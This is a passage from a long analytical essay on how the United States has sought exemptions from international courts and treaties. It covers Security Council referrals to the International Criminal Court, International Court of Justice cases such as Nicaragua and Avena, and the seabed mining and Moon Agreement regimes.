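Anne Patterson, the American representative, explained the abstention in the UN Security Council's *5158th meeting* (2005). She said the Council had included the exemption at her government's request, and she called it "precedent-setting". She argued that in future the Court should investigate citizens of non-members only if their own state consented or the Council decided it should. She also expected the Council to keep "firm political oversight" of the Darfur case. Like David Scheffer in 1998, she objected that only members could use the seven-year exemption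 from war crimes charges.

Sudan's representative reminded the Council that Sudan had not joined the Court either and said that the exceptions were for major powers. Algeria also complained of a double standard. Brazil supported the referral but abstained because of the exemption, while the Philippines voted in favour and warned that paragraph 6 was killing the Court's credibility "softly, perhaps". China took a stricter position than the United States. It would not accept the Court's jurisdiction over a non-member without that state's consent, and found such jurisdiction difficult to endorse even when the Council authorized it.

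The referral led the Court to issue warrants for Sudan's president, Omar al-Bashir, and to convict a militia leader, Ali Kushayb, in October 2025. UN News' *Security Council LIVE* (2026) noted that the Court's prosecutors were still reporting to the Council on Darfur in July 2026, in the same week that Marco Rubio began his campaign to dismantle the Court.

### Libya

The United States went further in February 2011, when Muammar Gaddafi's forces were killing protesters in Libya. It co-sponsored and voted for Resolution 1970, which referred the situation to the International Criminal Court, and the UN Security Council adopted it unanimously. In the Council's *6491st meeting* (2011), the American representative, Susan Rice, welcomed the referral without repeating Patterson's objections to the Court.

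Paragraph 6 kept the exemption, again giving non-members of the court exclusive jurisdiction over their own people, but this time only for operations that the Council had established or authorized. Fox News (2014) reported that the United States had demanded the provision and that other non-members on the Council, including China, Russia, India and Lebanon, strongly supported it. Brazil voted for the resolution this time but expressed strong reservations about the exemption, according to the United Nations' *In Swift, Decisive Action, Security Council Imposes Tough Measures on Libyan Regime* (2011).

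Three weeks later, the Council authorized military action to protect Libyan civilians, and NATO countries bombed Gaddafi's forces. The paragraph exempted American pilots in the campaign from the Court's jurisdiction, but not British and French pilots, because their countries had joined the Court.

It is unclear whether the Court would have to respect the exemption, and no prosecution has tested the question. AMICC (2011), an American coalition that supports the Court, argued that the Council can give orders to UN members but not to other international organizations, so the Court could ignore the exemption. AMICC nevertheless expected the Court to avoid the conflict. A counterargument is that the Council creates the Court's jurisdiction when it refers a non-member to it, and can therefore limit that jurisdiction.

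### Helping the Court over Ukraine

The Court had jurisdiction to investigate Russian crimes in Ukraine because Ukraine, then a non-member, had accepted it by declaration. The investigation did not require a referral from the Security Council, where Russia has a veto. Russia had not consented to the Court's jurisdiction, and the United States had objected to investigations of Americans on the same ground.

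Congress supported the investigation anyway. Senate Republicans led a unanimous resolution backing any investigation into crimes by Vladimir Putin (Ramcharitar 2025, *Correcting Course*). The Dodd Amendment of 2002 already allowed the United States to help bring foreigners to justice. Barack Obama's administration had relied on it to help deliver two African commanders, Bosco Ntaganda and Dominic Ongwen, to The Hague. But the amendment left gaps, which Just Security's *Unpacking New Legislation on US Support for the International Criminal Court* explains.

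Government lawyers read the amendment as covering only foreigners whom someone had already accused, so officials could not help the prosecutor identify suspects. A separate law prohibited direct funding, and the Court's investigators could not work on American soil. In December 2022 Congress allowed officials to help investigate foreigners before any accusation in cases related to Ukraine, and let the Court's staff investigate those cases inside the United States with the attorney general's agreement. It also lifted the funding ban for any case that the amendment covered, in Ukraine or elsewhere. The ban remained for cases against Americans and the allied officials and soldiers whom the 2002 act protects.

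In *US Congress Helps Boost Justice in Ukraine* (2023), Human Rights Watch welcomed the changes but called the American position on non-members a double standard. The funding rule also caused a practical problem, because money is hard to confine to one investigation and the prosecutor had said he would not accept contributions reserved for particular cases.

Another law, the Justice for Victims of War Crimes Act, let American courts try people accused of war crimes who were found in the United States, even if neither they nor their victims were American. In December 2023 federal prosecutors brought the first charges under the War Crimes Act of 1996, against four men from Russia's forces or allied units, as the Congressional Research Service's *The First Prosecution Under the War Crimes Act* (2023) describes.

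The new laws permitted help but did not require it, and the Pentagon resisted. Lloyd Austin, the secretary of defense, feared that the Court might later prosecute Americans. Just Security's *Is Pentagon Opposition to the International Criminal Court's Ukraine Investigation Relenting?* found General Mark Milley, the country's highest-ranking officer, far more open to helping, and the State Department also wanted to cooperate. Joe Biden put off a decision for months. In July 2023 he ordered the government to start sharing evidence, according to Reuters' *Biden orders US to share Russian war crimes evidence with ICC* (2023). Austin's fear was reasonable, because a government that gives the Court evidence against the citizens of one non-member will find it harder to argue that the Court has no authority over the citizens of another.

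### The aggression tribunal and the reversal of 2025

The exemption that shields American presidents from aggression charges at the Court also shielded Putin. Ukraine and its supporters therefore proposed a special tribunal for aggression, and the United States joined the core group of states planning it. *War Crimes in Ukraine* (Bowen and Weed, 2023) describes a disagreement over whether the tribunal should be a standalone international court or part of Ukraine's legal system with international elements. The Biden administration favoured the second option. It also supported a new centre in The Hague, run by the EU's criminal justice agency, that was gathering evidence of aggression.

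American support collapsed after Donald Trump returned to office in January 2025. In February the United States voted with Russia against a UN General Assembly resolution condemning the invasion, and Trump imposed sanctions on Karim Khan, the prosecutor who had obtained the warrant for Putin. In March the administration withdrew from the centre in The Hague. In November an American draft peace plan offered all sides full amnesty.

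European governments continued without Washington. Thirty-six states and the EU created the tribunal in May 2026 (Anderson, *The Special Tribunal for the Crime of Aggression enters its "skeleton phase"*, 2026). It needs sixteen ratifications to begin work. The United States is not among the first ten, and Ukraine's parliament approved the tenth on 25 November (h.ua, *Рада ратифікувала приєднання України до угоди про Керівний комітет Спеціального трибуналу*, 2026).

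### A double standard or a demand for Council control?

One defence of this record is that the United States has consistently wanted the Security Council to decide which cases international courts may hear. The Council created the Yugoslavia and Rwanda tribunals and referred Darfur and Libya to the International Criminal Court. American negotiators had asked for Council control before the Rome conference, Congress made an exception for Council tribunals in 2002, and Patterson stated the principle openly in 2005. There is also a respectable legal argument for this position, since Sudan and Libya had accepted the Council's authority by joining the UN but had never accepted the Rome Statute.

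This explains American policy well until about 2011, except for the exemptions. If a Council decision were enough to make a prosecution legitimate, the United States would not have needed paragraph 6 in resolutions the Council adopted. Council control also favors a country with a veto, since it exposes other countries' citizens to prosecution while letting the United States protect its own. The main exception is the 1999 review, which happened because the tribunal's statute was already in force when the bombing began.

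The Ukraine case is stronger evidence against the defence, because the United States helped even though the Council had not referred it. The United States had also helped with the cases against Ntaganda and Ongwen, which came from referrals by the governments of Congo and Uganda. It more consistently sought to protect Americans, and Council control was one way to do that.

The double standard may have been sincere. Jorgensen (2015), in *American Foreign Policy Ideology & the Rule of International Law*, studied policy toward the Court from 1993 to 2012 and concluded that officials acted on competing beliefs about what the rule of law requires, rather than trading law off against politics. Some sincerely thought that a country with worldwide military duties needed special protection. But such sincerity gives foreign governments little security. American help over Ukraine depended on who was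 president, and it ended within weeks of the change of president.

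## The International Court of Justice

The International Court of Justice (ICJ) hears disputes between states and cannot try individuals, including American soldiers and presidents. It can hear a case only if the states involved consent. The United States has consented several times, but has repeatedly withdrawn its consent after another country relied on that consent to bring a case against it.

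The ICJ sits in The Hague and has fifteen judges. The Congressional Research Service's *The Jurisdiction of the International Court of Justice (ICJ)* (2025) describes three ways a state can consent to the court's jurisdiction. It can accept compulsory jurisdiction, which means any other state that has done so can sue it. It can join a treaty with a clause that sends disputes about that treaty to the ICJ. It can also agree with another state to submit a dispute that has already arisen. Most cases involving the United States have rested on treaty clauses. Seventy-five states accept compulsory jurisdiction, and more than 300 treaties give the ICJ jurisdiction, according to Dunya News' *What is the International Court of Justice?* (2026). Britain is the only permanent member of the Security Council among the seventy-five.

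The ICJ's judgments are binding and cannot be appealed, but the court has no means of enforcing them. If the losing state does not comply, the UN Charter lets the winner turn to the Security Council, where the United States has a veto.

### The Connally reservation

The Senate approved compulsory jurisdiction, with conditions, by 62 votes to 2 on 2 August 1946, and Harry Truman's declaration of acceptance reached the UN later that month. *The United States Accepts the Optional Clause*, a legal commentary of the time, recorded that the declaration covered disputes with any other state accepting the same obligation. The draft already excluded disputes that were essentially within the domestic jurisdiction of the United States. Tom Connally, the Texas Democrat who chaired the Foreign Relations Committee, added the words "as determined by the United States of America" to this exclusion. His addition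 let the American government, rather than the judges, decide what counted as domestic, so it could stop a suit by declaring its subject domestic.

The United States invoked the reservation when Switzerland sued over shares in a chemical company that it had seized during the Second World War. The ICJ dismissed the case on another ground, because the Swiss owner had not finished its litigation in American courts. In his *Interhandel* dissent, the British judge Hersch Lauterpacht (1959) argued that a state that decides for itself whether it is bound has not accepted a legal obligation. He considered the entire American declaration invalid.

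The reservation also hurt the United States as a plaintiff. Compulsory jurisdiction is reciprocal, so any country the United States sued could use the same exemption in its defence. After Bulgaria shot down an Israeli airliner with Americans aboard in 1955, the United States sued. Bulgaria answered that the matter was domestic, and the United States dropped the case in 1960.

### Nicaragua v. United States

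On 9 April 1984 Nicaragua sued the United States for mining its harbours and for arming, training and paying the Contras, rebels who were fighting its left-wing Sandinista government. Three days earlier Secretary of State George Shultz had notified the UN that the American declaration accepting the court's jurisdiction would immediately stop covering disputes with Central American countries. But in 1946 the United States had promised to give six months' notice before ending its acceptance. In May the judges ordered the United States to stop restricting access to Nicaraguan ports, in particular by laying mines.

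American lawyers then made a serious argument against jurisdiction. Nicaragua had accepted the compulsory jurisdiction of the ICJ's predecessor in 1929 but had never completed the ratification needed to make its acceptance binding. On 26 November 1984 the International Court of Justice ruled that the 1929 declaration was still valid and that the ICJ's Statute had carried it over. It also held the United States to the six months' notice. Five of the sixteen judges, from the United States, Britain, Italy, Japan and West Germany, rejected the declaration as a basis for jurisdiction. Only two rejected the other basis, a disputes clause in a 1956 commercial treaty between the two countries. Nicaragua could therefore have brought at least part of its case without the declaration.

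On 18 January 1985 the United States announced that it would take no further part in Nicaragua's case against it. The Reagan administration argued that the ICJ was unsuited to judging an ongoing armed conflict, in which much of the evidence was secret, and that Nicaragua was using the case for propaganda. It also complained that the judges had refused to hear El Salvador, which had asked to intervene to argue that the court lacked jurisdiction.

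In October 1985 the administration gave notice that it was ending its acceptance of compulsory jurisdiction altogether. The State Department pointed out that fewer than a third of the world's states had followed the American example by accepting it. Abraham Sofaer, the department's legal adviser, told senators that the United States had never successfully brought another country before the ICJ under its declaration, although other countries had used the declaration to sue the United States. *United States Should Accept by a New Declaration the General Compulsory Jurisdiction*, an article opposing the decision, replied that the Connally reservation had made the United States a doubtful example. The Bulgarian case supports this reply, because the reservation had defeated an American suit.

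The International Court of Justice continued the case without the United States and ruled on 27 June 1986. The United States had argued that it was protecting El Salvador from rebels whom Nicaragua supplied with weapons. The court rejected this defence by twelve votes to three. It accepted that arms had crossed Nicaragua to the rebels, at least until early 1981, but did not regard this as an armed attack that could justify force in self-defence. It did not hold the United States responsible for every abuse the Contras committed, because Nicaragua had not proved that Americans controlled those operations.

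Another of the Senate's 1946 conditions excluded many disputes under multilateral treaties, so the judges could not base their ruling on the UN Charter. They relied instead on similar rules in customary international law, and found that the United States had broken those against using force, intervening in another state's affairs, violating its sovereignty and interrupting peaceful shipping.

The ICJ ordered the United States to stop and to pay reparations. Nicaragua took the judgment to the Security Council, where the United States vetoed two resolutions calling for compliance, on 31 July and 28 October 1986. Eleven members voted for each, and Britain, France and Thailand abstained. The UN General Assembly then called for compliance by 94 votes to 3, but it had no power to enforce the judgment. Nicaragua continued its claim for compensation until September 1991, when the new government of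 Violeta Chamorro, whom Washington had supported in the 1990 election, dropped it. According to the International Court of Justice's overview of the case, *Military and Paramilitary Activities in and against Nicaragua*, the United States told the judges that it welcomed the decision.

The United States could lawfully end its acceptance of the ICJ's compulsory jurisdiction, but it broke international law by ignoring the judgment. Under the Statute, which the United States had joined with the UN Charter, the ICJ settles disputes about its own jurisdiction. The American government thought the judges were wrong on that point, but a state that loses a jurisdictional dispute is still bound by the decision.

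### Foreigners on death row

The next confrontation came from ordinary American criminal cases. Under the Vienna Convention on Consular Relations, police who arrest a foreigner must tell him without delay that he may contact his country's consulate. In 1969 the United States joined both the convention and an optional protocol that let its members sue one another in the ICJ. State and local police often did not give this notice, including to some people who were later sentenced to death.

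Paraguay sued in April 1998 over Ángel Breard, whom Virginia was about to execute for murder. The ICJ ordered the United States to take all measures at its disposal to keep him alive until the court had decided the case. Secretary of State Madeleine Albright asked Virginia's governor to wait, but the Justice Department told the Supreme Court that the order was not binding. The Supreme Court refused to intervene, and Virginia executed Breard on 14 April.

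Germany went to the ICJ in March 1999 on behalf of Walter LaGrand, whose brother Karl had been executed in Arizona a week earlier. The judges issued a similar order within a day, but Arizona executed Walter hours later. Germany pursued the case, and in 2001 the ICJ held for the first time that its interim orders are binding. It also ruled that if American authorities again failed to inform a German of his consular rights and he then faced a severe sentence, the United States had to review the conviction and sentence, by whatever means it chose.

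Mexico brought a much larger case, *Avena*, in 2003. The following year the judges found that American authorities had failed to inform fifty-one Mexicans of their consular rights. They required American courts to consider whether the lack of consular help had harmed each defence, but did not order the United States to release the prisoners or cancel their sentences. Thomas Buergenthal, the American judge, voted with the majority. Oklahoma's governor commuted the death sentence of one of the prisoners, Osbaldo Torres, and cited the ruling among his reasons.

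George W. Bush's administration had argued against Mexico in The Hague, but on 28 February 2005 Bush issued a memorandum stating that the United States would comply with the judgment by having state courts give effect to it. To prevent another such ruling, his secretary of state, Condoleezza Rice, informed the UN a week later that the country was leaving the protocol under which Mexico had sued.

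Texas refused to follow the memorandum in the case of José Medellín, who had taken part in the rape and murder of two teenage girls in Houston. In *Medellín v. Texas* (2008), the Supreme Court sided with the state, six to three. All the justices accepted that the *Avena* judgment bound the United States internationally. But Chief Justice John Roberts wrote that the treaties behind the judgment were non-self-executing, so state courts did not have to apply it. He read the UN Charter's wording, that each member "undertakes to comply" with ICJ judgments, as a promise of future action by governments rather than an instruction to judges.

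Roberts also relied on the American veto in the Security Council. Because the Charter leaves enforcement to the Council, he reasoned, the United States had kept the option of not complying, and automatic enforcement by American courts would take that choice away from its elected leaders. He also concluded that the president could not turn the judgment into domestic law without Congress. In dissent, Stephen Breyer argued that the Constitution makes treaties the law of the land and that judges were well able to carry out this kind of review.

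In July 2008 the ICJ ordered the United States to prevent the execution of Medellín and four other Mexicans while it considered a further request from Mexico. Rice and the attorney general asked Texas for help, but Texas executed Medellín on 5 August. The ICJ later found unanimously that the United States had violated its order. Barack Obama's administration supported a bill to provide the missing reviews, but Congress never passed it. In 2011 the Supreme Court refused by five votes to four to delay the execution of Humberto Leal García while Congress considered the bill, and Texas executed him.

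The *Avena* case differs from Nicaragua's because the president tried to comply. He failed because the Constitution leaves criminal justice largely to the states and requires a statute to override them. Congress could have passed one. The Constitution thus allowed Texas and a reluctant Congress to defeat a promise that the president had made to another country and apparently meant to keep.

### Leaving the treaties that allow suits

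After 1985 other countries could still sue the United States under treaty clauses, and Iran did so several times under the Treaty of Amity, a 1955 agreement on trade and consular relations. In 2018 Donald Trump withdrew the United States from an international agreement limiting Iran's nuclear programme and reimposed sanctions, and Iran sued again. On 3 October the ICJ ordered the United States not to obstruct exports of medicine, food and aircraft safety equipment to Iran. That day Secretary of State Mike Pompeo announced that the United States was ending the treaty, which he called "39 years overdue".

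Palestine had also sued over the American embassy's move to Jerusalem, under a protocol to the Vienna Convention on Diplomatic Relations. The United States does not recognize Palestine as a state, and Trump decided to leave that protocol too. In *Remarks On the Withdrawal from the Optional Protocol on Dispute Resolution*, his national security adviser, John Bolton (2018), compared these decisions to Reagan's in the 1980s and Bush's in 2005. He called the ICJ "politicized and ineffective" and announced a review of every agreement that might still expose the United States to its binding jurisdiction. But he said the country would stay in the convention itself, and that he expected all other members to obey it.

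This is a narrow form of exemptionalism, since the United States remains bound by the rule but no longer accepts the court's jurisdiction over disputes about it. It also loses the right to sue other states under the protocol, so on paper it gains no one-sided privilege. The international lawyer Chimène Keitner warned that leaving treaties in response to unwelcome court decisions sets a destabilizing precedent, because governments have tried to replace force with litigation. The Senate had consented to both the treaty and the protocol but did not vote on leaving either.

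Withdrawal does not end cases that have already begun. In the International Court of Justice's *Certain Iranian Assets* (2023), the judges considered American laws that let victims of terrorism collect damages from Iranian property. They found that they had no jurisdiction over Iran's largest claim, for about $1.75 billion belonging to its central bank, but that the United States had violated the treaty in its treatment of other Iranian companies and owed compensation. The United States took part throughout the case. The International Court of Justice (2024) reported that Palestine's suit was also still pending.

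Ending the Treaty of Amity did make new suits harder to bring. To challenge American military operations since early 2025, Iran went instead to the Iran–United States Claims Tribunal, which the two countries created in 1981. *Case A-34*, an analysis by the British barristers at Doughty Street Chambers, explains that Iran relies on a 1981 American pledge not to intervene in Iran's internal affairs. In an earlier case, the United States called the pledge a "general political commitment" with no legal force. That case began in 1996 and is still pending, so Iran is unlikely to get an answer soon.

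Other democracies have also narrowed their consent to the court's jurisdiction. Canada did so in 2023. *Necessitated Negotiations* (Marquardt 2026) describes how Germany did the same in October 2025 in response to a suit by Nicaragua over the war in Gaza. But both countries still accept compulsory jurisdiction for some disputes, while the United States has accepted it for none since its 1985 notice took effect.

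### When the United States uses the court

In November 1979 Iranian militants seized the American embassy in Tehran, and the United States sued Iran within the month. It relied on both Vienna protocols and the Treaty of Amity, and has since left all three. Iran refused to appear. In May 1980 the ICJ ordered Iran to free the hostages and pay reparations, but expressed concern that the United States had attempted a military rescue while the court was preparing its judgment. Iran released the hostages in January 1981 under a negotiated settlement, and the United States dropped its claim for compensation.

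The United States has also accepted results it did not want. It and Canada let a panel of five ICJ judges draw their maritime boundary in the Gulf of Maine. The panel's decision, issued on 12 October 1984 during the hearings on jurisdiction in the Nicaragua case, gave Canada part of Georges Bank, a rich fishing ground that the United States had claimed in full. Both countries complied. In 1987, after leaving compulsory jurisdiction, the United States sued Italy over its treatment of an American-owned factory, and it accepted the ruling when it lost two years later. Iran sued the United States after an American warship shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988, killing 290 people. The United States settled the case in 1996 and agreed to pay the victims' families.

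These cases show that American governments do not reject the ICJ on principle. They have been most willing to accept its decisions on boundaries, property and compensation, where the stakes were limited and the United States had often chosen to go to court. They have resisted most when the judges examined the use of force or the death penalty.

In January 2026 the Trump administration announced that it was leaving sixty-six international organizations and might leave others, the American Society of International Law reported (ASIL 2026). The ICJ is harder to leave because every UN member is automatically a party to its Statute. On 12 March the administration voluntarily intervened in South Africa's case accusing Israel of genocide in Gaza and rejected the accusation, according to Middle East Eye (2026).

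The United States can intervene because it has joined the Genocide Convention, but it joined on condition that no state could sue it under the treaty without its specific consent. That condition defeated a suit by Yugoslavia over NATO's bombing in 1999. Karsu (2026) points out in *Four States File Declarations of Intervention in South Africa v. Israel* that if the United States intervenes, the ICJ's interpretation of the convention will bind it too. It will have to accept the judges' definition of genocide even if that definition is broader than it wants, although other states will still need its consent to sue it under the treaty.

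## The deep seabed and the Moon

The UN Convention on the Law of the Sea and the Moon Agreement cover minerals that lie outside every country's territory. Both treaties describe these minerals as the common heritage of mankind, meaning they belong to no state and everyone should benefit from their use. The United States has joined neither treaty. It has its own law for licensing American companies to mine the deep seabed, and it has promised them ownership of whatever they extract in space.

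### The seabed regime that Reagan rejected

In 1967 Arvid Pardo, Malta's ambassador to the UN, proposed making the deep seabed the common heritage of mankind. The United States supported the idea at first. Richard Nixon called for a treaty based on it in May 1970, and that December American diplomats voted for a UN General Assembly declaration that adopted the phrase. Developing countries hoped for a share of the income from mining, while American companies wanted secure rights to polymetallic nodules, potato-sized lumps on the ocean floor that contain manganese, nickel, copper and cobalt.

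Governments negotiated the Law of the Sea Convention from 1973 to 1982. Most of it covers navigation, fishing and coastal waters, but Part XI covers the seabed beyond national jurisdiction, which the convention calls the Area. *The United States to Issue Licenses and Permits for Commercial Seabed Mining* (2025), a note in an international law journal, explains that no state may claim sovereignty over the Area, and no state or company may acquire rights to its minerals except under the convention's rules. The International Seabed Authority, based in Jamaica, controls mining in the Area and must share the financial benefits fairly.

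The 1982 text also required a mining company to offer the Authority two sites of similar value, one of which the Authority kept for developing countries or for its own mining company, the Enterprise. The Enterprise could require the company to sell it mining technology. The text also limited seabed production to protect countries that mined the same metals on land.

Ronald Reagan sent his negotiators back in early 1982 to change Part XI, but they did not win enough changes to satisfy him. The conference adopted the convention on 30 April by 130 votes to 4, with 17 abstentions. Israel, Turkey and Venezuela joined the United States in voting against it. On 9 July Reagan announced that he would not sign. In his statement, published by the Reagan Library (1982), he pointed out that the countries that had voted no or abstained produced more than 60 per cent of the world's gross national product.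 He praised the rules on navigation and objected only to those on seabed mining, although he acknowledged that demand for the minerals did not yet justify mining them.

### The 1994 agreement

No major industrial country ratified the convention in the following decade, so the Authority risked starting work without the states that had the money and technology to mine. The UN secretary-general began informal talks in 1990 to bring them in. On 28 July 1994 the General Assembly adopted an agreement that rewrote much of Part XI. The vote was 121 to none, with seven abstentions, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Law of the Sea Convention and U.S. Policy*. The agreement dealt with each objection Reagan had listed.

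| Reagan's objection in 1982 | The change in 1994 |
|---|---|
| The rules would deter mining | Ended production limits and a fee of $1 million a year for each contract |
| The United States would have too little say | Guaranteed it a seat on the Authority's 36-member Council and let groups of states with similar interests block decisions |
| Amendments could bind the United States without its approval | Dropped a review conference that could have changed the mining rules by a three-quarters vote |
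| Companies would have to hand over technology, and national liberation movements might receive money | Ended compulsory technology transfer; the guaranteed seat let the United States block any plan for sharing revenue |
| Future miners had no assured access | Required the Council to approve applications that its experts recommend, unless two-thirds of its members vote to reject them |

The agreement guarantees a Council seat to the state that had the largest economy when the convention entered into force on 16 November 1994, if that state joins and wants the seat. That state is the United States, though the agreement does not name it, and the guarantee cannot pass to China however large its economy becomes. The seat is one of four for major consumers or importers of the metals, and any three of the four members can block most of the Council's important decisions. While the United States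 stays out, other countries fill all four seats.

The United States signed the agreement the day after the vote, and on 7 October Bill Clinton sent it to the Senate with the convention. UNCLOS Debate's *The 1994 Agreement explicitly dealt with and resolved concerns U.S. had with ratifying UNCLOS*, which argues for ratification, notes that American officials took part in the Authority provisionally until 1998. A 2004 Senate committee report concluded that the new terms had met the objections of the United States and other industrialized nations.

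### Why the Senate did not consent

Republicans won control of the Senate a month after Clinton submitted the convention. Jesse Helms, who opposed the International Criminal Court, chaired the Foreign Relations Committee from 1995 to 2001 and never brought the convention to a vote. In 2004 the committee approved it unanimously under a new chairman, Richard Lugar, but the Republican majority leader did not schedule a vote of the full Senate. George W. Bush asked senators to approve it in 2007. The committee voted 17 to 4 in favour, and its *Senate Executive Report 110-9* recommended consent with declarations, understandings and conditions, but the Democratic majority leader declined to schedule a vote of the full Senate. John Kerry held more hearings in 2012, but by July thirty-four Republican senators had declared their opposition, exactly enough to defeat the convention, and the full Senate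 has never voted on it.

The Navy was the convention's most influential supporter. The convention limits territorial waters to twelve nautical miles and lets warships, submerged submarines and aircraft pass through international straits. Six senior admirals and generals testified in favor of it in June 2012. They argued that customary law can shift as other states change their practice. They also argued that the United States would defend its navigation rights more easily as a member than by repeatedly sending ships to assert them.

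Business groups agreed. Oil companies wanted internationally recognized rights to the continental shelf beyond 200 nautical miles, and telecommunications companies wanted protection for undersea cables. Lockheed Martin, which held American licences to explore the deep seabed, said it could not justify the investment without the secure title the convention provides.

Opponents replied that the United States already had the rights that mattered. The Heritage Foundation's *Law of the Sea Treaty No Better Today Than During Reagan Years* argued that most of the navigation provisions only restate customary international law, and that no country had challenged the American 200-mile zone. Experience mostly supports this, since the US Navy has operated worldwide without the treaty for more than forty years. But some governments dispute that non-members have the same rights. When Iran signed the convention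 in 1982, it declared that only parties could claim the right of transit passage through straits, which matters greatly in the Strait of Hormuz.

Opponents also disliked giving an international body money and power. A member that extracts oil from its shelf beyond 200 miles must pay a share of the oil's value, starting at 1 per cent in the sixth year of production and rising to 7 per cent. The Authority distributes the money to other members. Sovereigntists saw this as a tax that foreigners could levy on Americans. The oil companies that would have borne much of the cost still supported the convention, presumably because they valued clear title more.

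In *Why Reagan Would Still Reject the Law of the Sea Treaty*, Groves (2007) argued that the 1994 changes would not have satisfied Reagan. He quoted Reagan's diary entry of 29 June 1982, which recorded a decision not to sign "even without seabed mining provisions". The entry is good evidence that Reagan's objections went further than his public statement, but it does not show what he would have done with the 1994 text. His former officials disagreed about that. George Shultz, his secretary of state, endorsed ratification in 2007, while Edwin Meese and William Clark opposed it.

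Groves also warned, less convincingly, that under Article 314 a body dominated by developing countries could amend the treaty over American objections. That article covers only amendments to the seabed mining rules, which the Council must approve by consensus, so an American delegate in the guaranteed seat could block them.

The senators who favoured the convention wanted exemptions too. The convention sends many disputes to compulsory arbitration or adjudication but lets members exclude military activities. The committee's proposed terms of consent included this exclusion and stated that each country alone would decide which of its activities were military. The Connally reservation had given the United States a similar power before the International Court of Justice.

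### What the concession achieved

Other governments rewrote a treaty largely to suit the United States, which still did not join. They may have mistaken a president's objections for the country's. American negotiators could identify what the executive branch needed, but they could not promise the votes of two-thirds of the Senate. Once the 1994 agreement had dealt with the specific complaints about mining, opponents relied more on objections of principle, and no redrafting could satisfy a senator who objected to any international body with its own revenue.

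Still, the record does not show that concessions to the United States are useless. Every president from Clinton to Barack Obama supported the convention, two committee votes heavily favoured it, and it might well have passed under a simple-majority rule. The changes also brought in other countries. Germany, Japan, France, Britain and Russia joined between 1994 and 1997, and the Authority had 170 members by October 2024. But the other governments did not make the new terms depend on American ratification. They permanently gave up technology transfer and production limits, and the United States can still claim its guaranteed Council seat whenever it joins.

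### Licensing under American law

In March 1983 Reagan set out the position that the United States has broadly kept since. He said the country would accept the convention's balance of interests on traditional uses of the sea, such as navigation and overflight, and would respect other states' coastal rights if they respected American ones (Reagan Library, 1983). He also proclaimed a 200-mile American economic zone, of a kind the convention recognizes. But he described deep seabed mining as a freedom of the high seas, open to all nations.

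American governments have largely observed the rules they accept in the Law of the Sea Convention, and they cite those rules against other countries, including China in the South China Sea. They have also used the rules to American advantage. In December 2023 the State Department applied the convention's formula to claim about a million square kilometres of continental shelf beyond 200 miles, but the United States has not joined the scheme under which members pay for production there.

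The United States relies on the Deep Seabed Hard Mineral Resources Act of 1980 for seabed mining. The Congressional Research Service's *Seabed Mining in Areas Beyond National Jurisdiction* (2024) explains that Congress meant the act as an interim measure until a treaty was in place, and that one of its stated purposes was to encourage such a treaty. The act lets the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) license American citizens and companies to explore for nodules and later mine them. NOAA issued four exploration licences in 1984. Two remain, both held by Lockheed Martin, and NOAA's *Deep Seabed Hard Minerals Mining* lists no permits for commercial mining. For three decades after the Authority opened, the United States did little more than renew old licences.

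On 24 April 2025 Donald Trump signed Executive Order 14285, which told officials to speed up permits for seabed mining. The order does not mention the International Seabed Authority or international law. Its main justification is that China dominates the supply of minerals used in batteries, electronics and weapons. American officials and companies could also point to the Authority's delays. By 2025 it had issued thirty-one exploration contracts but still had no rules for commercial mining, having missed its own target of 2020 and a 2023 deadline that the island state of Nauru had triggered. Gerard Barron, head of The Metals Company, a Canadian mining firm, accused the Authority's members of "repeatedly breaching" the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea by failing to finish the rules.

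Barron's company had worked within the international system through subsidiaries that are sponsored by Nauru and Tonga and hold exploration contracts from the Authority. Five days after Trump's order, its American subsidiary applied to NOAA for two exploration licences and a mining permit in the Clarion-Clipperton Zone, a nodule-rich stretch of the Pacific between Hawaii and Mexico. Leticia Carvalho, the Authority's secretary-general, responded that no state may exploit the Area's minerals outside the convention and that the ban also binds non-members. The European Commission agreed, and China accused the United States of violating international law.

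In January 2026 NOAA began letting companies apply for exploration and mining together instead of requiring them to complete exploration first. All but 285 of the 24,441 comments it received on the proposal opposed it or seabed mining altogether. NOAA's *Deep Seabed Mining* (2026), which sets out the rule and the agency's replies, restates the American legal position that the convention's provisions on traditional uses of the oceans are customary law binding on all states, but Part XI and the 1994 agreement are not. When one commenter asked NOAA to notify the Authority of applications, the agency replied that it already informs the public worldwide through its official notices.

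The combined application that The Metals Company filed in March covers about 65,000 square kilometres, compared with about 25,000 in its first request for a mining permit, Marine Technology News reported. NOAA found in its August notice *Deep Seabed Mining* (2026) that the application contained the required information, and it held a public hearing on 13 October. Conservation groups have sued over NOAA's certification of one of the company's exploration applications. They accuse the agency of withholding documents that the 1980 act entitles the public to examine, according to the Center for Biological Diversity's *Lawsuit Challenges Trump Administration Greenlighting of International Deep-Sea Mining Exploration Permit* (2026). On 9 November the company said it expected NOAA's decision on the combined application by mid-December 2026, according to Marine Technology News' *The Metals Company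 Hopes for US Seabed Mining Permit Decision Next Month* (2026). A mining permit would be NOAA's first.

The Authority has a stronger legal case on ownership than on licensing. Nearly every government accepts that no state can own the deep seabed, and the 1980 act disclaims American sovereignty or ownership there. It is harder to show that a country that rejected Part XI from the start needs the Authority's permission, since customary law does not bind persistent objectors. But American objections have not been entirely persistent. The United States voted for the common-heritage declaration in 1970, signed the 1994 agreement and then left new activity to the Authority for thirty years. Its signature may also oblige it not to defeat the agreement's purpose, under the rule on signed treaties that the United States accepts as customary law.

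Companies mining under an American permit would carry much of the risk. The Congressional Research Service warned that the convention's members might not recognize the permit and that the Authority could grant the same area to someone else. The permit holder would then have no legal way to defend its claim. Although Washington can exempt its miners from the Authority's rules, other countries could still refuse to recognize their title or buy their metal.

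Mining in American waters does not challenge the Authority's jurisdiction, because the convention lets coastal states mine their own continental shelves. The Interior Department handles these leases under a different law. It held its first auction of deep-sea mineral leases, off American Samoa, on 19 November 2026, although a judge had just thrown out the fisheries agency's approval of the sale, as The Northern Miner's *Court ruling clouds US seabed auction in South Pacific* (2026) reported. A private company bid $6 million for access to 31.5 million acres (about 127,000 square kilometres), according to Tomassoni's *Trump Administration Awards First-Ever Deep-Sea Mining Exploration Leases* (2026). The sale has drawn environmental protests.

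### The Moon Agreement

While diplomats were still negotiating Part XI, another UN committee wrote the common-heritage principle into a treaty on the Moon. The General Assembly adopted the Moon Agreement without a vote in December 1979. Article 11 declares the Moon and its natural resources the common heritage of mankind, and the agreement applies the same rules to other bodies in the solar system except Earth. It bars any state, company or person from owning the Moon's surface, subsurface or "natural resources in place".

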